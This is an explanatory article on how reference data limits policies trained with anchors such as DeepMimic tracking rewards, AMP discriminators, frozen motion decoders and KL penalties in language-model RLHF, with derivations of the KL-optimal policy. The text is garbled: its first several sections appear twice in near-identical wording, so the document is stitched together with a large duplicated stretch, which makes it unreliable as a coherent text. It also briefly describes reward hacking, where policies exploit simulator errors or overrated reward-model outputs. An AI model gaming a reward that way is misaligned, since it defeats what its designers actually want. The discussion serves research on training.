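# How gaps and flaws in reference data limit policies trained to stay close to it

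## What it means to hold a policy to a reference

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy takes in a description of the current situation and gives a probability to each action it could take next. A reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm shifts probability toward actions that led to more reward than expected. Many policies must also stay close to a reference distribution, which is existing behavior represented by recorded data or by another model. For simulated characters and robots, the reference is usually motion capture, which records the joint positions of people or animals over time. For language models, it is usually an earlier version of the same model, called a reference policy because it assigns a probability to every response.

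Suppose a simulated humanoid is rewarded for climbing higher on a wall, but its reference contains only recordings of people walking on flat ground, none of which show a hand bearing weight. Or suppose a language model is rewarded for correctly answering a math problem, but its reference policy produces the correct answer only about once in a million attempts. In both cases, the task requires behavior that is rare or absent in the reference. The anchor, the part of the training setup that keeps the policy near the reference, then opposes the reward.

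Designers accept this conflict because policies trained without a reference tend to go wrong. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) noted in *DeepMimic* that simple rewards for locomotion produce needless arm movements, peculiar gaits and unrealistic postures. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot only for following speed commands. It moved at 0.42 meters per second on a command of 0.4, but it did so by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which worked only because of inaccuracies in the simulator. Its cost of transport (mechanical power divided by weight times speed) was 14.0, against 1.07 for a policy trained to stay close to 4.5 seconds of dog movement. For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which response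 people would prefer, and a policy that maximizes this prediction alone can drift toward text that the reward model overrates. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated text, switches of language, and math reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in badly wrong answers among the results.

### Four forms of anchor

The most literal anchor is a tracking reward, which compares the policy with a recording frame by frame. In *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues turned each clip into a sequence of target poses and gave the character, at every time step *t*, the reward

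$$r_t = w^I r^I_t + w^G r^G_t$$

Here $r^G$ measures success at the task, $r^I$ measures similarity to the clip at that moment, and the two weights set the balance. The imitation part has four terms:

$$r^I_t = 0.65\,r^{pose}_t + 0.1\,r^{velocity}_t + 0.15\,r^{hands, feet}_t + 0.1\,r^{center\ of\ mass}_t$$

Each term equals 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the squared error grows. The pose term, for instance, is $\exp(-2\sum_j \theta_j^2)$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle in radians between the simulated and the recorded orientation of joint *j*. The term for hands and feet is $\exp(-40\sum_e d_e^2)$, with distances in meters, and the center-of-mass term is $\exp(-10\,d^2)$. If the climbing humanoid turns one shoulder a radian (57 degrees) away from the recorded pose, the pose term drops from 1 to 0.14. If its body is one meter above the recorded one, the last two terms drop almost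 to zero. But no term can fall below zero, so straying from the reference can lose the policy at most $w^I$ per step, and a large enough task reward outweighs that loss.

A looser anchor rewards general resemblance instead of a match with a particular frame. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP* (short for adversarial motion priors), trained a second network, the discriminator *D*, alongside the policy. It receives a transition, meaning two consecutive states of the body, and learns to output 1 for transitions from the recordings and −1 for transitions from the policy. Its output becomes a style reward, which the designers add to the task reward:

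$$r^S = \max\left[0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\right], \qquad r = 0.5\,r^G + 0.5\,r^S$$

A transition receives the full style reward if the discriminator scores it at 1. A score of 0 still gives a reward of 0.75, and a score of −1 gives none.

Suppose that style and task each have a weight of 0.5, that the task reward runs from 0 to 1, and that the discriminator scores every climbing transition at −1, which earns no style reward. A humanoid that strolls at the foot of the wall then collects 0.5 per step for style, and one that climbs perfectly collects 0.5 for the task, so climbing gains nothing. Escontrela and colleagues used weights of 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task, and with those weights strolling earns more than climbing. The assumption about the discriminator is harsh, though. The AMP discriminator receives joint rotations, velocities and the positions of hands and feet relative to the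 pelvis, but not height above the ground, so parts of a climb may resemble a step enough to earn some style reward.

Language models mostly use a third kind of anchor, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is applied late in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, starting from GPT-3, a base model that had learned only to predict internet text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses to about 13,000 prompts turned GPT-3 into an SFT model. Hired labelers wrote most of those responses. Labelers then ranked alternative responses to 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts adjusted the SFT model to score well with the reward model, while the KL penalty discouraged it from diverging from the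 reference policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model. In a more recent variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model.

With *x* for a prompt and *y* for a response, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective of the last stage as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right]$$

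The average in the KL term runs over the policy's own responses, so the penalty grows large when the policy often writes what the reference policy would rarely write. The coefficient β sets the price. Return to the answer with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference. A policy that gives this answer every time has a divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At β = 0.1 that costs 1.4, more than a reward of 1 for being right. At β = 0.01 it costs 0.14. And if the reference gave the answer a probability of exactly zero, the penalty would be infinite at any β above zero. (The best policy under this objective has a known formula: it reweights the reference probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.)

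Besides guarding against a faulty reward model, the penalty preserves qualities that the reward isn't meant to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge only the style of a text, such as how positive it sounded, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. That part of the goal was specified only by the reference. When they let the policy move further from the reference, the reward rose and the samples became less natural.

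Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use a KL penalty as of 2026, but there is no consensus that it is the right measure of closeness. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it a heuristic and argues for the χ² divergence instead, computed over the states and actions that a policy visits. The same line of work defines reward hacking by comparison with the reference policy. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), it occurs when optimizing a stand-in reward leaves the policy with less true reward than the reference. Under this definition, merely matching a poor reference does not count as reward hacking.

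The last form of anchor contains no penalty. Designers first train a network to turn short codes into movements like those in the recordings, then freeze it, and let the new policy act only by choosing codes. Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues (2018), in *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control*, built an early version from 2,707 expert policies, each of which reproduced one snippet of motion capture. If *z* is the code, *s* the state of the body and *g* the goal, the setup is

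$$z_t \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t, g), \qquad a_t = \mathrm{Decoder}(s_t, z_t), \qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^G_t\Big]$$

where γ, a number no greater than 1, discounts later rewards. The objective counts only the task. The reference acts through the decoder, which training can no longer change.

*Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (Belli, Modugno and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, derived from 27 clips of walking, running, sprinting, jumping, and falling and getting up. At each step, the policy picks one of 1,024 code entries at each of eight stages, and the decoder adds the chosen entries together. To see what the stages contribute, the team trained policies with fewer of them and commanded a speed of 3 meters per second in simulation. The robot stood still with one stage, reached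 0.07 meters per second with two, and reached 2.88 with three. Because the decoder and the task stayed the same, this is a fairly clean case of a limit in the action interface that reward alone did not overcome.

A policy can depart from the recordings even when its decoder is frozen. Peng and colleagues point out in *AMP* that a policy can choose codes unlike any the decoder received in training, which can lead to unnatural movement. In an extreme case, Belli and colleagues removed the part of the input code that carries information about the body's own state, and the robot fell within a few control steps in essentially every run. So the decoder can produce movements that no one recorded, but nothing in its training makes them useful for a task such as holding on to a wall.

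### Coverage and quality

A reference can fall short in coverage or quality. Coverage is how much probability or data it gives to the behavior a task needs. Quality is how free it is of errors, physical impossibilities and unwanted habits.

Suppose a robot must climb a ladder, and its designers can choose between two datasets, each with a problem that more of the same data wouldn't fix. One is an hour of flawless walking, which is high-quality data but has no coverage of the task. The other is an hour of ladder climbing, which has plenty of coverage, but every grip in it is wrong. Its motions were converted from a human actor to the robot's shorter arms, and this conversion (called retargeting, a common source of such errors) left each hand closing on air three centimeters short of the rung.

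Coverage is a matter of degree, unlike support, which is the set of behaviors to which a distribution gives nonzero probability. The one-in-a-million answer is within the reference policy's support but is very poorly covered. Coverage also depends on what the anchor compares. In one *AMP* experiment, the task was to walk up to a target and punch it. The 15 clips showed people walking or punching, but none showed both. The policy still learned to do one after the other because the style reward scores only pairs of consecutive states, and the clips supplied nearly all the pairs the policy needed. Under a reward for tracking a single walking clip, the same punch would have been a large departure from the reference.

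### Four senses of "ceiling"

The claim that the reference sets a ceiling on the policy can mean at least four things, which call for different remedies.

The behavior may be *forbidden*, meaning that no policy the setup allows can produce it or that the penalty for it is infinite. Examples are a response with zero probability under the reference policy and a movement that a frozen decoder cannot produce from any choice of codes. More training will not help, so the designers have to change the reference or the anchor.

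More often, the policy could produce the behavior, but the anchor takes away more reward than the task adds, as with the humanoid that does better by strolling. A smaller β or a larger task weight can remedy this, but it also weakens protection against the failures that led designers to add an anchor.

Sometimes training fails to find the behavior that would earn the highest total reward. This can happen even when the reference has no gaps.

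## What it means to hold a policy to a reference

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy takes in a description of the current situation and assigns a probability to each action it could take next. A reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. Many policies must also stay close to a reference distribution, which is existing behavior from recorded data or another model. For simulated characters and robots, the reference is usually motion capture, which records the joint positions of people or animals over time. For language models, it is usually an earlier version of the same model, which is called a reference policy because it assigns a probability to every response.

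A simulated humanoid might earn more reward the higher it climbs a wall, while its reference data contains only recordings of people walking on flat ground, with no clip of a hand bearing weight. A language model might be rewarded for solving a math problem that its reference policy gets right about once in a million attempts. In both cases, the task requires behavior that is rare or absent in the reference. The anchor, the part of the training setup that keeps the policy close to the reference, then works against the reward.

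Designers put up with this conflict because policies without an anchor tend to go wrong. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) noted in *DeepMimic* that simple rewards for locomotion produce needless arm movements, peculiar gaits and unrealistic postures. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot only for following speed commands. It moved at 0.42 meters per second when commanded to move at 0.4, but it did so by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. Its cost of transport (mechanical power divided by weight times speed) was 14.0, against 1.07 for a policy anchored to 4.5 seconds of dog movement. In language models, the weak point is often the reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer. A policy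 that maximizes this prediction alone can drift toward text that the reward model overrates. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists some of the results: repeated text, switches of language, and math reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in badly wrong answers.

### Four forms of anchor

The most literal anchor is a tracking reward, which compares the policy with a recording frame by frame. In *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues turned each clip into a sequence of target poses and gave the character, at every time step *t*, the reward

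$$r_t = w^I r^I_t + w^G r^G_t$$

Here $r^G$ measures success at the task, $r^I$ measures similarity to the clip at that moment, and the two weights set the balance. The imitation part has four terms:

$$r^I_t = 0.65\,r^{pose}_t + 0.1\,r^{velocity}_t + 0.15\,r^{hands,\,feet}_t + 0.1\,r^{center\ of\ mass}_t$$

Each term equals 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the squared error grows. The pose term is $\exp(-2\sum_j \theta_j^2)$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle in radians between the simulated and the recorded orientation of joint *j*. The term for hands and feet is $\exp(-40\sum_e d_e^2)$, with distances in meters, and the center-of-mass term is $\exp(-10\,d^2)$. For the climbing humanoid, turning one shoulder one radian (57 degrees) away from the recorded pose cuts the pose term from 1 to 0.14, and a body one meter above the recorded one loses practically all the reward for hands,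 feet and center of mass. But no term can fall below zero, so the anchor can reduce the reward by at most $w^I$ per step, and a large enough task reward outweighs it.

A looser anchor rewards general resemblance instead of a match with a particular frame. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP* (short for adversarial motion priors), trained a second network, the discriminator *D*, alongside the policy. It receives a transition, meaning two consecutive states of the body, and learns to output 1 for transitions from the recordings and −1 for transitions from the policy. Its output becomes a style reward, which the designers add to the task reward:

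$$r^S = \max\left[0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\right], \qquad r = 0.5\,r^G + 0.5\,r^S$$

A transition the discriminator scores 1 earns the full style reward. A score of 0 earns 0.75, and a score of −1 earns nothing.

Suppose that the style and task rewards are each weighted 0.5, that the task reward runs from 0 to 1, and that the discriminator scores every climbing transition at −1, which earns no style reward. A humanoid that strolls at the foot of the wall then earns 0.5 per step for style, and one that climbs perfectly earns 0.5 for the task, so climbing gains nothing. Escontrela and colleagues used weights of 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task, and at those weights strolling earns more. Scoring every climbing transition at −1 is a harsh assumption, though. The AMP discriminator's inputs are joint rotations, velocities and the positions of hands and feet relative to the pelvis, but not height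 above the ground, so parts of a climb may resemble a step closely enough to earn some style reward.

Language model training mostly uses a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, applied late in the process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this process for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which started from GPT-3, a base model trained only to predict internet text. Hired labelers wrote example responses, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts produced an SFT model. Labelers also ranked alternative responses to 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts adjusted the SFT model to score well with the reward model, with the original SFT model as the reference policy. A more recent variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable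 rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer.

With *x* for a prompt and *y* for a response, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective of the last stage in essentially this form:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right]$$

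The average in the KL term runs over the policy's own responses, so the penalty grows large when the policy often writes what the reference policy would rarely write. The coefficient β sets the price. Return to the answer with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference. A policy that gives this answer every time has a divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At β = 0.1 that costs 1.4, more than a reward of 1 for being right. At β = 0.01 it costs 0.14. And if the reference gave the answer a probability of exactly zero, the penalty would be infinite at any β above zero. (The best policy under this objective has a known formula: it reweights the reference probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.)

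Besides guarding against a faulty reward model, the penalty can preserve qualities that the reward doesn't measure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge only the style of a text, such as how positive it sounded, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Only the reference supplied that part of the goal. When they let the policy move further from the reference, the reward rose and the samples became less natural.

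Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use a KL penalty as of 2026, but *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it a heuristic and argues for measuring closeness with a different divergence, χ², computed over the states and actions that a policy visits. In the same line of work, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) says that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a stand-in reward ends up with less true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, a policy that only matches a poor reference does not count as reward hacking.

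A frozen decoder works without any penalty. Designers first train a network to turn short codes into movements like those in the recordings, then freeze it, and let a new policy act only by choosing codes. Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues (2018), in *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control*, built an early version from 2,707 expert policies, each of which reproduced one snippet of motion capture. If *z* is the code, *s* the state of the body, *a* the action and *g* the goal, the setup is

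$$z_t \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t, g), \qquad a_t = \mathrm{Decoder}(s_t, z_t), \qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^G_t\Big]$$

where γ, a number no greater than 1, discounts later rewards. The objective counts only the task. The reference acts through the decoder, which training can no longer change.

*Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (Belli, Modugno and colleagues, 2026) derives a decoder for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, from 27 clips of walking, running, sprinting, jumping, and falling and getting up. At each control step, the policy picks one of 1,024 code entries at each of eight stages, and the sum of its picks steers the decoder. The team also trained policies with fewer stages and commanded a speed of 3 meters per second in simulation. The robot stood still with one stage, moved at 0.07 meters per second with two,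 and reached 2.88 with three. Because the decoder and the task stayed the same, this is a fairly clean example of a limit that came from the available codes and that reward alone did not overcome.

Even a frozen decoder lets a policy produce movements that are not in the recordings. Peng and colleagues point out in *AMP* that a policy can choose codes unlike those the decoder met in training, which can produce unnatural movement. In an extreme case, Belli and colleagues zeroed the part of the code that their network computes from the robot's own posture and motion, and the robot fell within a few control steps in essentially every run. Nothing in the decoder's training makes such unrecorded movements useful for a task like holding on to a wall.

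### Coverage and quality

A reference can fall short in coverage or quality. Coverage is how much probability or data it gives to the behavior a task needs. Quality is how free it is of errors, physical impossibilities and unwanted habits.

Suppose a robot must climb a ladder, and its designers can choose between two datasets. One is an hour of flawless walking, which is high-quality data but doesn't cover the task. The other is an hour of ladder climbing, which covers the task well, but every grip is wrong because each hand closes three centimeters short of the rung. Retargeting, which converts the human actor's motion to fit the robot's shorter arms, introduced this error, as it often does. Another hour of the same kind of data would not fix either problem.

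Coverage is a matter of degree, unlike support, which is the set of behaviors a distribution gives any probability above zero. The one-in-a-million answer is inside the reference policy's support but is very poorly covered. Coverage also depends on what the anchor compares. In one *AMP* experiment, the task was to walk up to a target and punch it. The 15 clips showed people walking or punching, but no clip showed both. The policy still learned to do one after the other, presumably because the style reward depends only on pairs of consecutive states and the clips contained most of the pairs it needed. Under a reward for tracking a single walking clip, the same punch would have been a large departure from the reference.

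### Four senses of "ceiling"

The claim that the reference sets a ceiling on the policy can mean at least four things, and they call for different remedies.

The behavior may be *forbidden*, meaning that no policy the setup allows can produce it or that the penalty for it is infinite. Examples are a response with zero probability under the reference policy and a movement that a frozen decoder cannot produce from any choice of codes. More training will not help, so the designers have to change the reference or the anchor.

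In other cases, the policy could produce the behavior, but the anchor takes away more reward than the task adds, as with the humanoid that earns more total reward by strolling. A smaller β or a larger task weight fixes this, but it also weakens protection against the failures that led designers to add an anchor.

Training can fail to find the behavior that would earn the highest total reward, even when the reference has no gap. When Peng and colleagues gave an AMP policy a single front-flip clip to imitate and no other task, it settled on shuffling forward without falling. *DeepMimic* addresses such cases by starting training episodes at random frames of the clip, some of them in mid-air, so that the policy experiences the rewarding part of a flip before it can jump. Under that method, a gap in the recordings removes both the reward for the missing movement and the starting points from which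 training might have discovered it. In language models, the penalty for departing from the reference also interacts with the search for better behavior. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small model on arithmetic and found that a few critical tokens strongly affected the outcome. Changing the KL penalty to favor exploration on those tokens made training more efficient.

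A policy can fail to produce a movement because the decoder cannot express it or because the policy has not found it, and the two failures look the same from outside. Merel and colleagues devised a way to tell them apart. Their system included an encoder that mapped a new clip to codes for reproducing it. On clips where the result scored less than half as high as the expert, they searched for better codes directly. This raised the median score from 43% to 78% of the expert's, so the decoder could already perform much better than the encoder's codes had allowed. They suspected that the decoder was also slightly undertrained on rare movements such as jumping and walking backward.

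A *copied flaw* arises because the anchor rewards resemblance to the reference, including its defects. This can happen even when the reference data has no gaps and search doesn't fail, and better training makes the copy more faithful. The ladder-climbing robot, for example, learns to close its hand short of the rung. It will unlearn this only if the miss lowers the task reward enough to outweigh the anchor, and many defects, such as an awkward gait or a verbal habit, don't affect the task reward at all.

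The available kinds of evidence differ in what they can show about these four senses. Researchers can prove mathematically what an exactly stated objective forbids and what it penalizes, but they need further assumptions about sampling to predict what training will find. They can separate the senses experimentally by changing one thing at a time, such as adding the missing clips, lowering β, training for longer, or deliberately damaging the data. Released systems are the hardest to interpret because an outside observer rarely knows both the reference and the strength of the anchor, so the same failure could fit any of the four senses.

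## Mathematical results on the best policy an anchor allows

The KL penalty is the easiest anchor to analyze, because its objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, that objective is $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$. With $r(y)$ for the reward of response *y*, the policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

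The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

### Where the formula comes from

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the formula from one fact: a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Take any policy π and measure its divergence from π*. Since $\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{ref}(y) + r(y)/\beta - \log Z$, the result is

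$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \log Z$$

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log *Z* is the same for every policy, so *J* is highest when the divergence from π* is zero, which happens only at π = π*. For any other policy, *J* is lower by exactly β times that policy's divergence from π*.

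The proof assumes that β is above zero and *Z* is finite. An upper limit on the reward guarantees a finite *Z*. The proof also assumes that π can be any distribution, including ones no real network could represent.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) reaches the same formula by calculus, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1. The derivation shows that at the optimum, the quantity

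$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

is the same for every response. This is the reward of a response minus the charge for making it more common than it was in the reference. If one response had a higher net reward than the others, shifting some probability toward it would raise the objective, so the policy would not yet be the best one.

Dymetman traces this result to work in control theory by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s and writes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

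### When the reference probability is zero

If the reference gives a response zero probability, so does the best policy, whatever the reward, because the exponential factor multiplies zero. Such a response stays forbidden for any β above zero, however small. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) writes the best policy one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As β approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary planning for maximum reward, but only over the tokens to which the reference gives some probability. Setting β to exactly zero removes the anchor and allows the other tokens too.

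Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero. Their last layer, a softmax, converts finite scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and an exponential is never zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every permitted finite response therefore has a positive probability unless someone masks out tokens. But that probability can be extremely small. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with a reference probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Because nearly every long response is individually improbable, coverage depends on the total probability of all the responses that would complete the task.

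Poor coverage can look like missing support. Wu and colleagues calculate that if none of 8,192 sampled answers to a question is correct, the chance of success per answer could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. If it were that high and a correct answer earned a reward of 1, the best policy at β = 0.1 would be right 89% of the time.

The prohibition also depends on the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty averages over the policy's responses. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also analyzes the reverse direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference's responses. This anchor penalizes the policy for abandoning what the reference does, but not directly for doing something new, and its best policy can put probability where the reference has none if the reward there is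 higher. The distinction has some practical importance because, according to evidence the paper cites, GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models with verifiable rewards, may have estimated this second divergence by accident.

### The price of a rare behavior

Suppose a task needs a behavior that the reference policy produces with probability *p* = one in a million. The behavior earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The formula for the best policy then reduces to

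$$\pi^*(\text{behavior}) = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

| β | How often the best policy shows the behavior | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.0724 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is the natural one.

At β = 0.1, a complete switch to the behavior (13.8 nats, as calculated earlier) incurs a penalty of 1.38, which exceeds the reward of 1. The best policy still makes the behavior about 21,600 times as common as it was, because the first increases in probability add less penalty than reward. The increase stops at 2.2%, where the penalty on the behavior, 0.1 × ln(21,600) or about 0.998, nearly equals the reward. Halving β to 0.05 makes the behavior nearly universal.

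The behavior's probability reaches 50% when β equals the reward advantage divided by $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. Because of the logarithm, this threshold falls slowly as the behavior gets rarer. With a reward advantage of 1, it is 0.145 for a one-in-a-thousand behavior, 0.072 for one in a million and 0.048 for one in a billion.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked a prediction of this kind in a small simulation. Two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, but the higher-reward answer was only about 15% as likely as the other under the reference. According to the formula, the preferred answer should switch at β ≈ 0.132. The policies they trained favored the lower-reward answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward answer at β = 0.10.

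They also describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. With a reward advantage of 1, the halfway point is then a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, so the penalty rules out almost nothing. If a model trained this way never shows a behavior that would earn it a full point of reward, a failure of search is a more likely cause than the penalty. The ceiling set by the penalty matters more when β is around 0.1, or when the behavior earns only slightly more reward than the alternatives.

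The same β can also have very different effects with different reference policies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another paper by Dymetman, calculates the β that makes the best policy correct 90% of the time. This β is 0.45 if the reference is correct half the time and 0.23 if it is correct a tenth of the time. For the one-in-a-million case, the same formula gives 0.062. Dymetman argues that designers should choose a target success rate and calculate β from it, though this requires an estimate of the reference's success rate.

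In the coverage example with β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million behavior has a probability of 2.2% under the usual penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$. If the penalty is on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi)$ instead, the formula in GX-Chen and colleagues gives a probability of about 90%.

### How much reward a KL budget can buy

Designers can also cap the divergence directly instead of setting its price. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, bounds what any policy can gain under such a cap. For a reward between 0 and 1, the bound is

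$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[r] \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})}$$

With rewards in this range, the gain cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. The proof then uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. A budget of 0.02 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 0.1, and 0.5 nats allows at most 0.5. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and becomes uninformative.

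The bound holds however the policy was trained, but it ignores coverage, so it is far too generous when the needed behavior is rare. For a reward of 0 or 1, Dymetman gives the exact minimum cost of raising the success rate from *p* to μ:

$$\kappa(\mu) = \mu\ln\frac{\mu}{p} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}$$

Raising a behavior's probability from 50% to 100% requires a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference policy. Raising it from one in a million to 50% gives the same gain in reward but requires 6.2 nats. With a budget of 1 nat, the general bound would allow a gain of 0.71, but under the exact formula, a behavior that starts at one in a million could reach only about 9.5%.

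The bound also assumes a bounded reward, and Mroueh objects that most reward models can output any number. The square-root form still holds under the weaker assumption that rewards under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as under a bell curve. If that curve has variance σ², the limit is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. No training algorithm can exceed this limit at a given KL, so raising it requires a reference that produces extreme rewards more often.

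A cap on KL divergence usually applies to an average over prompts, so a policy can still move far from the reference on a few of them. For example, a policy could diverge by 13.8 nats on one prompt in a hundred, match the reference on the rest, and average only 0.14 nats. A small reported divergence therefore doesn't show that the policy stayed close to the reference on every prompt.

### A flaw that leaves the reward unchanged

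Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels *Z* and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

When the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the best policy keeps the reference's proportions. Suppose 70% of the reference policy's correct answers cite a source that doesn't exist, and the program that grades answers checks only the final number. Then 70% of the best policy's correct answers also contain a fake citation, whether β is 1 or 0.001. This is a copied flaw in the strict sense. Neither better optimization nor a weaker penalty removes it, as long as β stays above zero.

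A modest deduction for the flaw makes it less common. If a fake citation lowers the reward by 0.2 and β is 0.1, the odds of a flawed answer fall from 70:30, or 2.33, to 2.33 × e⁻² = 0.316, which is a flaw rate of about 24%. The rate is 46% at β = 0.2 and 4% at β = 0.05.

Errors in the reward are amplified in the same way. If a reward model mistakenly scores fake citations 0.2 higher, perhaps because they look scholarly, the flaw rate at β = 0.1 rises from 70% to about 95%. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. A weak penalty therefore removes flaws that the reward model scores even slightly lower, but entrenches those it scores slightly higher.

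The overall flaw rate can rise even when the reward does not depend on the flaw, provided the flaw is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. For example, if the reference is correct 10% of the time, and the flaw appears in 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its overall flaw rate is 43%. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference restricted to its correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model, and the overall flaw rate rises to 70%.

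At β = 0, the proportions are no longer fixed. Every policy that is always correct scores the same, whether it cites fake sources always, never or 70% of the time, so the outcome depends on the details of training.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a way to cancel the reference's proportions among good responses while keeping the penalty. For each response *y* whose reward passes a threshold, they replace the reward with

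$$r(z) + \beta\left(\log\pi_{ref}(z) - \log\pi_{ref}(y)\right)$$

where *z* is one fixed good response. Substituting this into the formula for π* removes $\pi_{ref}(y)$, so every good response ends up equally likely. That helps with coverage of rare good answers. It is no cure for a flaw the reward ignores, because flawed and clean answers still get equal treatment. With just one flawed and one clean answer, it would turn a 70:30 split into 50:50.

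### Anchors for bodies and robots

For a robot joint, a reference policy usually gives a normal distribution over possible actions. If the trained policy's distribution has the same standard deviation σ and its center is a distance *d* away, the KL divergence is *d*²/(2σ²). Moving a joint target by 0.2 radians therefore produces a divergence of 0.5 nats when σ is 0.2 radians and 50 nats when σ is 0.02. The penalty for the same change depends on how narrow the reference distribution is, which may have little to do with how good the reference policy is.

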